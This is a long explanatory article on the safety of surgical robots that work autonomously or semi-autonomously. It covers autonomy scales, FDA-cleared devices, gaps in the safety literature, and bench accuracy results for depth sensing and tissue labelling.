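# Safety of surgical and medical robots that act autonomously or semi-autonomously

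## What it means for a medical robot to act autonomously

Surgical robots are computer-controlled machines that hold or move instruments in a patient's body. The best known is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) reports that there are almost 7,000 da Vinci units worldwide and that they have been used in over 10 million procedures.

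In medical robotics, "autonomy" usually refers to robots that carry out part of a procedure themselves, unlike the da Vinci, which only follows its surgeon's hand movements. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, by Agler (2026) of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a device as autonomous if it can perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention. This definition includes insulin pumps that adjust their own dose as well as surgical robots.

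### Three machines

The da Vinci is a teleoperated robot. The surgeon sits at a console a few steps from the patient, watches a camera feed and moves a pair of hand controls, and the instruments in the patient copy those movements. The computer converts hand movements into joint movements and filters out tremor, but it generates no path of its own, as Chinzei points out in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (2019). Chinzei led the group that wrote the first international safety standard for surgical robots.

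The TSolution One, formerly called ROBODOC, prepares bone for hip and knee implants. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) describes how it works. Before the operation, the surgeon places titanium pins in the patient's leg, and a CT scan records the bone and the pins together. Software turns the scan into a path for the cutter, which the surgeon checks. In the operating room, the pins serve as landmarks for aligning the plan with the patient's leg, a step called registration. The robot then mills the cavity much as a factory machine cuts a metal part, while the surgeon watches.

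The newest kind of research robot works without a preset path. A camera captures images of the tissue, and a learned controller (software trained on data, such as recordings of surgeons) uses the latest images to select the robot's next small movement. This cycle repeats after each movement. According to *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, advances in machine learning have enabled surgical robots to imitate realistic surgery without human help. Experimental robots of various designs have also completed subtasks (bounded parts of an operation) on soft tissue. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of how surgeons and robots share work, mentions robots joining two ends of intestine under supervision and in controlled conditions.

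### Sensing, planning and acting

Roboticists describe all such machines with the same loop, in which the machine senses its surroundings, plans, acts, and starts again. With a da Vinci, the surgeon does the sensing and planning. The bone mill goes through most of the loop once, slowly, with a scan on one day and the cutting on another. The camera-guided robot repeats the loop continually.

The bone mill's plan stays correct only while the bone stays in the position recorded at registration. Bone at least keeps its shape, which Yip and Das give as the reason orthopaedics was among the first fields to automate. Their claim that surgeons can register plans to bone without fail and without loss of accuracy is too strong, because their own chapter reports an error of up to 2 mm for a robot that locates markers on the skull, which is just as rigid. Registration is harder still for soft tissue.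 The brain shifts inside the skull during an operation, so a scan from before surgery goes out of date and the surgeon needs new images.

In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues distinguish automatic from autonomous behaviour. An automatic system is predictable. It makes small adjustments to its controller settings when conditions vary, but fails if they vary too much. An autonomous system can cope with a large change by replanning its task, which requires broader knowledge of the task than an automatic system has.

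By this test the bone mill is automatic once it starts to cut. If the leg moves far enough, the machine cannot switch to a better plan, so someone has to stop it and repeat the registration. The camera-guided robot counts as autonomous, although Attanasio and colleagues had in mind explicit planning with logical rules and structured knowledge. A learned controller may contain no plan that an engineer could read, only a trained response to images. This matters for safety because an engineer can inspect a milling path before the operation but cannot do the same for a learned controller's movements, which are not determined until the camera sees the tissue.

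### The levels of autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed the scale that most later authors use, taking the idea from the levels of automation for cars. The examples below are theirs, except that the da Vinci and the Mako, a robotic arm for joint replacement, replace the general types they describe.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | The da Vinci |
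| 1, robot assistance | The human keeps continuous control and the robot guides or restrains the movement | The Mako, which resists when the surgeon pushes the cutter past a set boundary |
| 2, task autonomy | The human starts a specific task and the robot performs it | A robot that sews a row of stitches where the surgeon has indicated |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies and the human selects or approves one | A powered leg prosthesis that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts by itself |
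| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates while a senior surgeon supervises (hypothetical) |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robot that performs an entire operation alone (hypothetical) |

The surgeon lets go of the tool in the step from level 1 to level 2. Yang and colleagues describe this as a change from continuous to discrete control, in which the surgeon gives an instruction, then monitors the robot and steps in if necessary. The Mako stays at level 1 because the surgeon drives the cutter throughout, inside a software boundary called a virtual fixture. Yip and Das see little technical reason for the surgeon to hold the tool, and attribute it mainly to the FDA's approval process and the agency's judgement of how much a computer could safely take over.

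### Four functions instead of one number

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, has published a technical report on medical equipment with "a degree of autonomy". The report, TR 60601-4-1 (IEC, 2017), offers manufacturers guidance on risk management and usability. As Nagy and Haidegger explain, it recommends describing the degree of autonomy through four functions: *generating* options, *selecting* one, *executing* it and *monitoring* how it goes. A human, the machine or both together can perform each function.

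With the TSolution One, software generates the cutting path from the scan, the surgeon selects the path by reviewing and approving it, and the robot executes it. The surgeon and the robot share the monitoring, since the surgeon watches the cutter and the robot tracks its own progress. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) places the same machine at level 3 on the scale from 0 to 5, because the robot produces a plan specific to the patient.

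If the surgeon supplied all the parameters of the plan, the "generate" function would pass to the human and the robot would drop to level 2, although the cutter would move through the bone exactly as before. Listing the four functions shows which one changed hands, which the level number alone does not. A drawback of this approach is that the technical report contains three methods for estimating the degree of autonomy and, as Chinzei notes, no way to convert results between them.

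### What the FDA has cleared

Lee and colleagues also made the most thorough count of surgical robots on the US market by level of autonomy. They searched three FDA databases, screened 37,981 records and grouped successive versions of the same machine, which left 49 distinct surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They defined each level by who generates, selects, executes and monitors the surgical actions, and assigned each robot the highest level its capabilities reached.

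Forty-two of the 49 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. None reached level 4 or 5. The level 2 group is mixed:

- The AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the surgeon has completed a treatment map.
- The CorPath GRX, which a physician steers by joystick during heart and blood vessel procedures, has a set of automated movements.
- The Senhance moves its own camera.
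- The TMINI is a handheld bone tool that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand.

The iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 and the ARTAS iX are at level 3, along with the TSolution One. The Mona Lisa proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide. The ARTAS harvests hair follicles for transplants, tracking each follicle and adjusting when the patient moves. The FDA first cleared the Mona Lisa and the ARTAS in 2011 and the TSolution One in 2015. Eight years then passed without a new machine at that level.

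Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1. Just two robots had FDA submissions that described machine learning, which helped with registration, camera control and measurement. Three more, including the ARTAS, were marketed as using machine learning, but their FDA summaries did not mention it. Judging by the FDA documents, the robots in hospitals at the end of 2023 had little in common with a research robot whose learned controller moves the instruments.

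The count has some weaknesses. A single researcher did the screening and relied partly on manufacturers' websites. A handheld tool like the TMINI, which the surgeon holds throughout, could arguably be classed as level 1. Lee and colleagues also reserve level 0 for surgery without a robot and include teleoperation in level 1, whereas Yang and colleagues and Attanasio and colleagues put teleoperation at level 0. A reader comparing the two scales might think the da Vinci gained some autonomy between 2017 and 2024, but only the definition changed.

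More robots have been cleared since 2023, but none above the highest level of autonomy already cleared, as far as published sources show. Agler describes Moon Surgical's Maestro, which uses machine learning to recognise instruments in the camera image and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen one centred. The implant maker Zimmer Biomet (2025) reports that a knee replacement robot from Monogram, a company it was acquiring, was cleared in March 2025 as a "semi-autonomous" system, and expects it to be on sale by early 2027.

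Monogram began a clinical study of a "fully autonomous" version in July 2025. The company's founder told MedTech Dive, a trade news site, that its first use on a living person was "flawless", but the founder has a commercial interest in the robot and was describing a single operation. Despite the "fully autonomous" label, Lee and colleagues' definitions would put the robot at level 3, not level 5, if a surgeon still approves the plan and watches the cutting. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a newer review, still relies on the count of 49 and reports no level 4 or 5 device in clinical use.

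### Where the levels mislead

Sources give three different autonomy levels to robots that cut bone to an approved plan under supervision. Lee and colleagues place the TSolution One at level 3. *Surgery 4.0*, an article on the future operating room, places robotic bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery, in which the lasers carry out a programmed sequence after the surgeon has set the parameters. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* places dental robots that drill the jawbone to a preoperative plan at level 2. A claim that a robot "operates at level 4" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who graded it and by which definition.

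The level of autonomy also doesn't measure how hard the task is. Nagy and Haidegger add two more scales, one for the complexity of the task and one for the complexity of the surroundings. The scale for surroundings starts with training phantoms, which are artificial models of anatomy ranging from a board with pegs to a realistic silicone organ. Ex vivo tests, on tissue removed from the body, rank higher. In vivo tests, in a living animal or person, rank highest because breathing and heartbeat move the tissue.

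Most research on automating surgical subtasks takes place in simple test settings. Nagy and Haidegger found that researchers mostly use simplified silicone phantoms, and that the training exercise they automate most often is peg transfer, in which the robot moves small objects from one peg to another. A robot can be rated level 2 for autonomy whether it works on a pegboard or inside a moving abdomen.

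### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers use the words *harm*, *hazard* and *risk* more strictly than most people do. Harm is injury or damage to health, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. These definitions come from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, which the safety standard for surgical robots also follows.

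The bone mill's spinning cutter is a hazard in every operation, though in most it hurts nobody. If the leg shifts after registration and the cutter's path now runs through a ligament, the hazard can reach the patient, and engineers call this a hazardous situation. The harm would be a severed ligament. Estimating the risk requires knowing how often such shifts go unnoticed and how badly the injury disables people.

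Factories manage robot hazards mainly by keeping people away from the robots. Chinzei points out that this cannot work in surgery, where the robot has to touch the patient and usually enter the body. An anaesthetised patient can't pull away, and a movement that would be harmless outside the body can kill inside it.

Yang and colleagues expected the risk of a malfunction that harms the patient to increase as human oversight decreases and the robot does more of the perceiving and deciding. According to Chinzei, however, one of the most important messages of the IEC technical report is that a higher degree of autonomy does not necessarily mean a higher risk, nor a lower degree a lower risk.

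The IEC position holds up better as a general rule, because risk includes the severity of harm, which depends on the procedure. A level 3 robot that misjudges a hair follicle leaves a small wound in the scalp, while a teleoperated instrument that slips beside a major artery can be fatal. Yang and colleagues may still be right about a single procedure, if the surgeon's attention had kept errors from reaching the patient. According to Chinzei, the technical report also allows for this, finding that autonomy adds no new hazards but can add new sources of hazardous situations, such as an operator losing track of what the machine is doing, as has happened in fatal aviation accidents.

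## How little has been published on the safety of medical autonomy, and why

Researchers have published little on whether more autonomy makes a given operation more dangerous, though data could settle the question. *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, a 2022 review by Müller, Jung and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart, compares how engineers in different industries keep autonomous machines safe. It discusses 14 contributions on ground vehicles and only three on medical robots.

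### The Stuttgart count

Müller and colleagues searched the engineering database IEEE Xplore and Elsevier's database ScienceDirect for work on autonomy and safety published between 1 January 2016 and 7 April 2020. They matched their search terms against titles and metadata, not full text, and found 204 publications. They then dropped papers that did little to answer their research questions, repeated an approach they had already covered, or dealt with the effect of security on safety, which left 40. Besides the papers on vehicles and medical robots, these include five on aircraft and drones, four on ships and underwater vehicles, two on smart manufacturing, and a group on general methods.

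The three medical papers have little in common:

- Ye and colleagues (2020) built a monitoring framework for a robot that takes brain biopsies semi-autonomously. It uses both hardware and software to avoid collisions, and they checked it in simulation and by experiment. Müller and colleagues find it very specific to its use.
- Ma and colleagues (2019) designed a controller for a flexible endoscope, a bendable tube with a camera. The controller keeps movement inside the body to a minimum, to spare the patient accidental wounds, and gave promising results in a comparison with a rigid endoscope.
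- Haidegger (2019), in *Autonomy for Surgical Robots*, surveyed what surgical robots could already do autonomously and proposed a scale for grading them.

Only the first two present a way of making a robot safer, so the comparison with ground vehicles is closer to 14 against two.

Müller and colleagues also sorted the papers by safety task. They name five tasks that any autonomous system faces in some form: monitoring for unexpected conditions, planning safe actions, keeping the machine's model of its surroundings up to date, making its decisions understandable to people, and assessing risk. The medical papers covered only monitoring and planning. The work on aircraft and drones focused mainly on keeping the model up to date. That task should matter at least as much in soft tissue, which changes shape as the robot works on it.

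The review looked for safety methods that one industry could borrow from another, which could help a field with so few of its own. Some of its findings suggest that surgery can't borrow much from cars. The most common measure of safety for vehicles is the distance to the nearest obstacle, but a surgical robot has to touch what it works on. Of the approaches reviewed, 63% leave humans out, whereas every cleared surgical robot has a clinician in charge. In 23% of the approaches the surroundings never change, and in another 47% the surroundings change but the machine's models of them do not. Only nine approaches update their models in any fundamental way, and all nine update only a map.

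### How far to trust the count

Müller and colleagues aimed for a representative set and thought they had one, but they chose their 40 papers for new approaches rather than counting everything published, which affects the comparison between fields. If ten groups had published similar collision-avoidance methods for cars, the selection would have left out most of those papers as repeats. Such repeats are more likely in a field with many papers, so the real gap between cars and medical robots may be wider than 14 papers to three. The medical count is also so small that one more paper would raise it by a third.

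Other features of the search probably made the medical count too low. Müller and colleagues did not search PubMed, the main index of medical journals. Their review is missing at least two relevant papers from the search period: Yang and colleagues' paper on levels of autonomy, in *Science Robotics*, and Chinzei's paper on the safety standard, in *Acta Polytechnica Hungarica*. Neither journal belongs to the IEEE or Elsevier. Since they accepted Haidegger's survey, Müller and colleagues might well have accepted these papers too, which would have raised the medical count from three to five.

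The search term is another weakness. Müller and colleagues give it as "autonomy* AND safe*", where the asterisk stands for any further letters. Read literally, "autonomy*" does not match "autonomous". A search for "autonom*" matches both words, and Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025) used that form in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*. The Stuttgart search still found some papers that use "autonomous", such as Ma and colleagues' paper, whose title begins with the word. That paper's metadata may have included "autonomy", or the database may have matched related words automatically. Müller and colleagues also tried variations but quote only one, "autonomy AND safety", which has the same problem. This flaw would have affected every industry in the review, so it casts more doubt on the totals than on the ratio between cars and medical robots.

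### Safety research under other names

A search for "autonomy" and "safety" also misses work that uses neither word. Engineers were writing about the safety of surgical robots well before autonomy became a standard keyword. By 1994 they had described hardware, software and user-interface problems in robots for surgery and rehabilitation, and suggested what a safety system for these robots should contain, hoping to start a consensus.

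Guiochet, Motet and colleagues, in an overview for a French engineering encyclopaedia, treat the safety of medical robots as a branch of dependability, the study of whether people can justifiably rely on a system. The article focuses on risk management and certification, and its example is a robot for remote ultrasound scans. They give the transfer of responsibilities from surgeon to robot as one reason designers took up safety analysis. This transfer is close to what later authors call autonomy, though neither the abstract nor the introduction uses the term.

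Clinicians use other words for safety. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery*, a review of literature up to April 2025, searched for patient safety using the terms "complication", "adverse event", "morbidity", "mortality", "error", "infection" and "readmission". A surgeon who reports how many patients bled after a robotic procedure has published safety data, even if the abstract doesn't contain the word "safe". Similarly, an engineer who measures how far a robot's needle lands from its target would normally report the result as accuracy rather than safety.

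Some treatments use autonomous machines but aren't described that way. *Surgery 4.0* gives the example of radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while the clinician supervises. Studies of complications after radiosurgery, laser eye surgery or robotic bone milling are evidence about the safety of medical autonomy, but they usually appear in each specialty's journals, under the name of the treatment. Even researchers who write about autonomy in surgery sometimes prefer a gentler term. Fiorini, Goldberg and colleagues (2022), in *Concepts and Trends in Autonomy for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, use "surgeon-assist", by analogy with driver-assist functions in cars.

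The Stuttgart review therefore supports only the claim that, between 2016 and 2020, few papers in two engineering databases treated autonomy and safety in medicine together. It doesn't establish that nobody has studied the safety of medical robots. The rest of the evidence is spread across several literatures that rarely use the same terms.

### Later counts

No one seems to have repeated the Stuttgart comparison between industries. Three later reviews give an idea of how the medical literature has grown, although each covers a different part of it:

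- Vasey, Lippert and colleagues (2022), in *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, looked for machine learning meant for use during robotic operations. They searched MEDLINE and EMBASE, two medical databases that Müller and colleagues had left out.
- Colan and colleagues looked for robots that help a surgeon during keyhole surgery, for instance by moving the camera or holding tissue.
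- *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (2026) covers learned controllers, including those trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward.

| Review | Studies included | Where the tests took place | What it reports about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasey and colleagues | 129, from 2010 to May 2022 | 116 in simulation or on artificial materials, 9 on removed tissue, 4 in live pigs | No separate category for safety outcomes |
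| Colan and colleagues | 32, from 2015 onwards | 62% on phantoms, 19% in simulation, 19% ex vivo | Mostly workload, speed and usability |
| *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* | 220, from 2015 to early 2026 | About 65–70% in simulation only (an estimate) | Under 3% used explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation aligned with regulation |

The number of studies is much larger than three, but safety is still a minor theme in them. Most of the studies Vasey and colleagues found measured how well the software did its task, such as recognising an instrument in an image. Only 28 of the 129 (22%) used efficacy outcomes, and these also varied from study to study. Vasey and colleagues conclude that even systems with similar aims are measured too differently for anyone to compare their performance or safety. They also excluded some of the autonomous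 machines closest to patients, including those for radiosurgery and straight needle insertion. They counted only systems that rely mainly on machine learning, which rules out a bone mill following a fixed plan.

Colan and colleagues began with 888 records and read 96 papers in full. They rejected 41 of the 96 for not reporting human factors, meaning effects on the people who work with the robot, such as mental workload. A supervised robot is only as safe as the arrangement between it and its supervisor, so those 41 papers left out information that matters for safety. The papers that did report human factors found mostly benefits, such as shorter task times and less effort. The summary of 19 studies with a surgeon at a console contains few measures of possible harm. One study lists a collision rate, and another reports how far the cuts strayed from the intended path.

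The figure of under 3% in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* is the most striking of the three and also the least reliable. It would mean at most six of the 220 studies, but the review describes the 220 in one place as the studies that met its criteria and in another as all the references it cites, including guidance documents and background reading. It also describes several of its other percentages as qualitative estimates made without a systematic count. The 3% is best read as the impression of experienced researchers that such work is rare. The review does detail a few examples, including controllers that block movements outside a permitted range and one that returns control to the surgeon when its uncertainty is too high.

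These reviews mostly measure how far researchers considered safety in their designs and tests. None of them gives an injury rate, because almost none of the work involved patients. Vasey and colleagues found no clinical studies, even after searching trial registers, and the 2026 review found no report of a controller trained by reinforcement learning operating autonomously in a living person.

Researchers name different gaps, depending on their interests. Vasey and colleagues ask for common standards of evaluation and reporting. Colan and colleagues found that matching the robot's behaviour to an individual surgeon's preferences was a problem in 20 of their 32 studies. They also want robots to better recognise which stage an operation has reached. According to *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, nobody has solved how to hand control safely between robot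 and surgeon mid-task, and simulators do not routinely include bleeding, smoke or worn instruments. Researchers also rarely check their safety methods against what regulators would require.

In *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) call the methods operators use to make sure that a robot is working correctly "comparatively underexplored", although the surgeon remains legally and ethically responsible for the outcome. In sensing, developers test registration methods mainly for accuracy and pay less attention to whether the surgeon could notice a wrong result. In planning, proposals for software that explains its recommendations remain largely conceptual. For movement, surgeons will need quick ways to judge the robot's level of confidence and to step in without disrupting the operation. The article is a short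 review that does not count studies, so it shows what specialists consider missing but not how much.

### Why there is so little

In the Stuttgart review, Müller and colleagues say little has been published because there are few autonomous medical systems to write about. Citing Haidegger, they note that only subtasks or single functions of medical robots have any autonomy. They add that medicine is so safety-critical that a developer must clear many hurdles to certify an autonomous system, which is why only a few, very specific ones exist.

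There is good evidence that the systems have little autonomy. Vasey and colleagues reviewed 129 studies, of which 97 involved level 1 autonomy, 30 involved level 2 and two involved level 3. The robots cleared for sale in the United States show much the same pattern. In *Autonomous Surgical Robotics at Task and Subtask Levels*, Nagy and Haidegger give a technical reason why research stays with subtasks: soft organs cause "grave difficulties" for autonomy.

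The shortage of autonomous robots in hospitals explains the lack of clinical safety data much better than it explains the lack of laboratory data. It limits what researchers can learn from patients, but a laboratory can still measure how often its suturing robot tears tissue or what happens when blood covers the camera. By 2022 there were at least 32 studies of systems at level 2 or 3 in which researchers could have made such measurements a main result.

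The part about certification is more speculative. Haidegger, who works in surgical robotics, agrees that there is resistance in surgery to the new hazards that come with more complex machines, and holds that the lack of benchmarks and standards for autonomy has been a major barrier. But neither he nor Müller and colleagues measured the effect on publications, and Attanasio and colleagues write that the long and costly certification process does not discourage researchers from building prototypes, even though the devices have a minimal chance of reaching patients. If they are right, certification reduces the number of products far more than the number of papers.

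Aviation also has demanding safety standards, yet Müller and colleagues, who call safety "a huge topic" there, discuss five papers on it, more than they found for medicine. The comparison is imperfect because most of those papers concern drones, for which the standards are still taking shape. Smart manufacturing contributed only two papers, fewer than medicine, although it has no patients and a factory is far more controlled than an operating room. Strict regulation is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for medicine's low count.

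Attanasio and colleagues think one reason autonomy has progressed slowly is that the few very large companies that dominate surgical robotics are in no hurry to change a profitable arrangement. The law may also make these companies cautious. Because a teleoperated robot makes no decisions, Intuitive Surgical has been able to claim that the surgeon bears all responsibility unless the machine breaks down. Attanasio and colleagues report that only two of the more than 3,000 lawsuits filed against the company up to 2016 reached trial. That defence would be harder to use for a robot that chose its own movements. These incentives plausibly explain why companies have sold so little autonomy, but no one has shown that they also reduce the amount of published safety research.

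Some of the work could be confidential. Manufacturers have to analyse the risks of their machines before they can sell them, but they have little reason to publish the files. Vasey and colleagues suggest intellectual property as one possible reason why they found no clinical studies. Another is that researchers who test a complete robot don't describe its AI components. They offer both as conjectures, but disclosure was poor in the studies they reviewed. In 53 of the 129 studies (41%), researchers did not say exactly which robot they had used, and many did not describe key parts of the software.

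There are other signs that companies and researchers share little. The da Vinci robots that hospitals use run closed software, which, according to *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, limits outside access to data on forces and joint torques. *Robot-assisted spinal surgery*, a review from September 2026, removed statements about three commercial products because no matching peer-reviewed paper or regulatory document supported them. This evidence doesn't show how much safety analysis companies keep in their files, so readers can't use a count of publications to distinguish an unstudied robot from one whose studies are secret.

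Unfavourable results may also go unpublished. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* notes few negative results and few recorded failures in its field, though it could not test statistically for publication bias. The results that are published may be unreliable. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (2024), which covers robotic surgery as a whole, most of it teleoperated, reports that researchers and industry have close ties and often fail to disclose them. Several of the authors it reviews found that studies with such ties tended to report more favourable results. It also cites the complaint that most trials are small, come from a single hospital and lack effective controls.

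The simplest explanation is that the field is young. Vasey and colleagues also mention this, and their figures give it some support, since 54% of the studies they reviewed appeared in the last three and a half years covered by their search. Researchers in a new field tend to show first that something works and study later how it fails. But if youth were the main cause, safety should take up a growing share of the work as the field matures. The 2026 estimate of under 3% gives no sign of that so far, although there is no comparable earlier figure.

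## Laboratory measurements of seeing and locating tissue

A robot that cuts or stitches by itself has to locate its target, often to within a few millimetres. Researchers can measure this accuracy on a laboratory bench without risk to patients, and they have published many such measurements since the start of 2025.

Suppose a robot has to remove a small tumour from inside the liver through keyhole incisions. Finding the tumour takes five steps:

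1. Calibrate the camera, so that software can convert a spot in the image into a direction in space, relative to the robot's arm.
2. Estimate depth, the distance from the camera to each point on the tissue.
3. Label the tissue, marking which parts of the image are liver, vessel, fat and so on.
4. Register the scan, because the tumour lies below the surface and only a scan made before surgery records its position.
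5. Track the instruments, because the software also needs the position of the robot's own blade.

Cho and colleagues point out that a sensing error corrupts every later step, however good the planning software and mechanics are.

### Calibrating the camera

A camera image records the direction of each point but not its distance. Software needs the focal length and distortion of the lens to convert pixels into directions. Engineers usually measure these by photographing a board with a known pattern from several angles. They then work out where the camera is relative to the robot's arm, a step called hand-eye calibration.

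*Medical SLAM in an autonomous robotic system*, an older doctoral thesis by Roberti, used a grasping task to measure the combined error of camera and robot arm. A camera located a ring at nine positions on a board, and the arms of a da Vinci robot reached for it. The error was the distance by which an arm missed the ring.

A camera's calibration can go out of date during an operation. Aich, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Ex-Vivo to In-Vivo Gap*, note that surgeons frequently zoom and refocus, which changes the focal length. If the software for a two-lens camera uses a focal length that is 5% too long, it overestimates every distance by 5%, or 3 mm at a working distance of 60 mm. The robot would then push its blade 3 mm too deep, which could be enough to pierce the bowel and let its contents leak into the abdomen.

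### Measuring depth

Surgical cameras with two lenses work somewhat like a pair of eyes. Software finds the same spot in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, a quantity called the disparity. The distance to the spot is then

*Z* = *f* × *B* ÷ *d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the lenses and *d* is the disparity in pixels. Small matching errors matter much more at a distance. With lenses 5 mm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a spot 50 mm away has a disparity of 100 pixels, and a matching error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 0.5 mm. At 100 mm, the same one-pixel error changes it by about 2 mm.

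The method depends on finding spots that look the same in both images but different from their neighbours, and tissue has few of them. *Endoscopic Depth Estimation Based on Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists obstacles including smooth surfaces with little texture, instruments that block the view, tissue that changes shape, reflections from wet membranes and smoke from heated tools. Reflections are especially troublesome because a bright highlight appears at a different place on the tissue for each lens. If the software matches the two highlights, it calculates the depth of a point that isn't on the surface. When the estimated distance is too long, the blade goes too deep. When it is too short, a stitch can miss part of the bowel wall and later leak.

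Measurement errors can be small under good conditions. *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* (2025) describes a test in which a two-lens surgical camera pointed straight down at a ruler and software estimated the distances between pairs of marks. Every error was within 1 mm, and the averages were below 0.5 mm.

This was an easy test because a ruler is flat, dry and covered in sharp marks. It also measured the distance between two marks, not the distance from the camera to the ruler, so it could miss an error that affects all depths equally. If the camera were 100 mm above the ruler and every depth reading were 5 mm too long, the measured distance between two marks 10 mm apart would be only 0.5 mm too long.

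Many surgical cameras have only one lens, so software has to infer depth from what it has learned about shading and shape. *Augmenting Real-time Visualization in Minimally Invasive Surgery with Particle Filtering* (2026) reports a mean error of 3.4 mm for one such method on surgical images, at distances of 10 to 65 mm. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 5.3 mm, so some errors were well above the average. In a separate test on a phantom, the method agreed well with a two-lens reference camera, but that camera was not designed for such short distances and sometimes gave no valid reading.

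Aich and colleagues had a similar problem with reference data. They tested their own single-lens method on SCARED, a public collection of images of pig anatomy, and found an average error of 5.1% of the true distance, or about 3 mm at 60 mm. The true distances came from a scanner that projects patterns of light, and glare interferes with its measurements. In the most reflective frames, which made up 301 of the 551 in the test, only about 20% of pixels had a usable reference value, compared with about 53% in the least reflective frames.

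Oddly, the average error was lower in the most reflective frames (4.5%) than in the least reflective ones (5.9%). Glare is unlikely to have helped, and a more plausible explanation is that the test could score only the pixels where the scanner had worked, which are probably easier for the software too. The wettest patches of tissue, where the depth estimate is most doubtful, contributed little to the score.

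Aich and colleagues state in their abstract that the method cuts one measure of error by more than 17% in highly reflective conditions, but in their results the cut is about 5% compared with the strongest earlier method.

### Labelling tissue

Depth measurements locate a surface but don't identify the tissue, so software also assigns each pixel a label such as "liver" or "artery". Researchers usually score these labels with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the software's outline and a human's outline, divided by the sum of the two areas. A score of 1 means the outlines match perfectly and 0 means they don't overlap.

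In *ATLAS* (2026), de Jong, Jaspers and colleagues trained labelling software on videos of 14 kinds of keyhole and robotic operation. The collection contains 121,018 labelled frames from 100 videos, and they kept 20 of the videos for testing. The best version of the software scored 0.70 on average. Two people who independently labelled the same test frames agreed at 0.85, so human labels are not exact either.

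The average combines very different scores for different structures. The software scored 0.89 for the liver and 0.86 for the gallbladder, but only 0.35 for arteries, 0.33 for bile ducts and 0.17 for major nerves. It therefore did worst on some of the structures a surgeon most needs to avoid. Cutting an artery causes bleeding, and cutting a nerve can permanently disable the muscle or organ it serves.

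Some of this difference comes from how the score works. If the software draws a 10-pixel-wide vessel 3 pixels to one side, the Dice score drops to 0.70. The same shift in a 200-pixel-wide organ leaves the score at about 0.99. In one example from an operation to remove part of the colon, however, the software missed a thin artery and vein in every frame shown.

The predicted labels also change from frame to frame. Only about 52% of artery pixels kept the same label over 12 consecutive frames, less than a second of video. If a robot used these labels to set a virtual fixture around an artery, parts of the boundary would keep vanishing and reappearing.

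Some labels are too coarse for the decision a robot would have to make. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon cuts the cystic duct, which drains it, and must leave the common bile duct intact. Cutting the common bile duct by mistake is among the most serious injuries in gallbladder surgery. De Jong and colleagues merged these ducts into a single "bile duct" class before training, so a robot couldn't use even perfect predictions of that class to determine which duct to cut.

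### Blood, smoke and dim light

The effects of blood and smoke are hard to isolate in recordings of real operations. Smoke, for example, appears when a hot instrument touches tissue, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the instrument's position. To avoid this problem, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SegSTRONG-C*, recorded da Vinci instruments moving in front of animal tissue. They then had the robot replay exactly the same movements with fake blood, with fog from a machine and with the camera light turned down, so that each degraded frame had a matching clean one.

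The task was to label the instruments, which are easier to recognise than tissue. The table gives Dice scores for three programs, one of them trained in two ways.

| Software | Training images | Clean | Blood | Smoke | Dim light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnUNet | Clean only | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| UNet++ | Clean only | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SAM 2, a general-purpose program | None from this test | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
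| UNet++ | Clean and degraded | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

nnUNet and UNet++ performed equally well on clean images, yet nnUNet lost far more accuracy when there was blood. A developer who tested only on clean images would have had no reason to prefer one over the other.

The software sometimes labelled white wisps of smoke as instruments, and it missed the parts of the instrument that blood covered. A robot that relied on these labels might stop for an obstacle that isn't there, or treat the hidden part of its own gripper as tissue.

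The last row of the table shows that much of the loss came from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a learned system was trained on and those it is used in. Training on degraded images almost removed the loss for blood and smoke. This took extra data equal to about 80% of the clean training set for blood and about 20% for smoke. In dim light, some loss remained after retraining, probably because a dark image contains less information.

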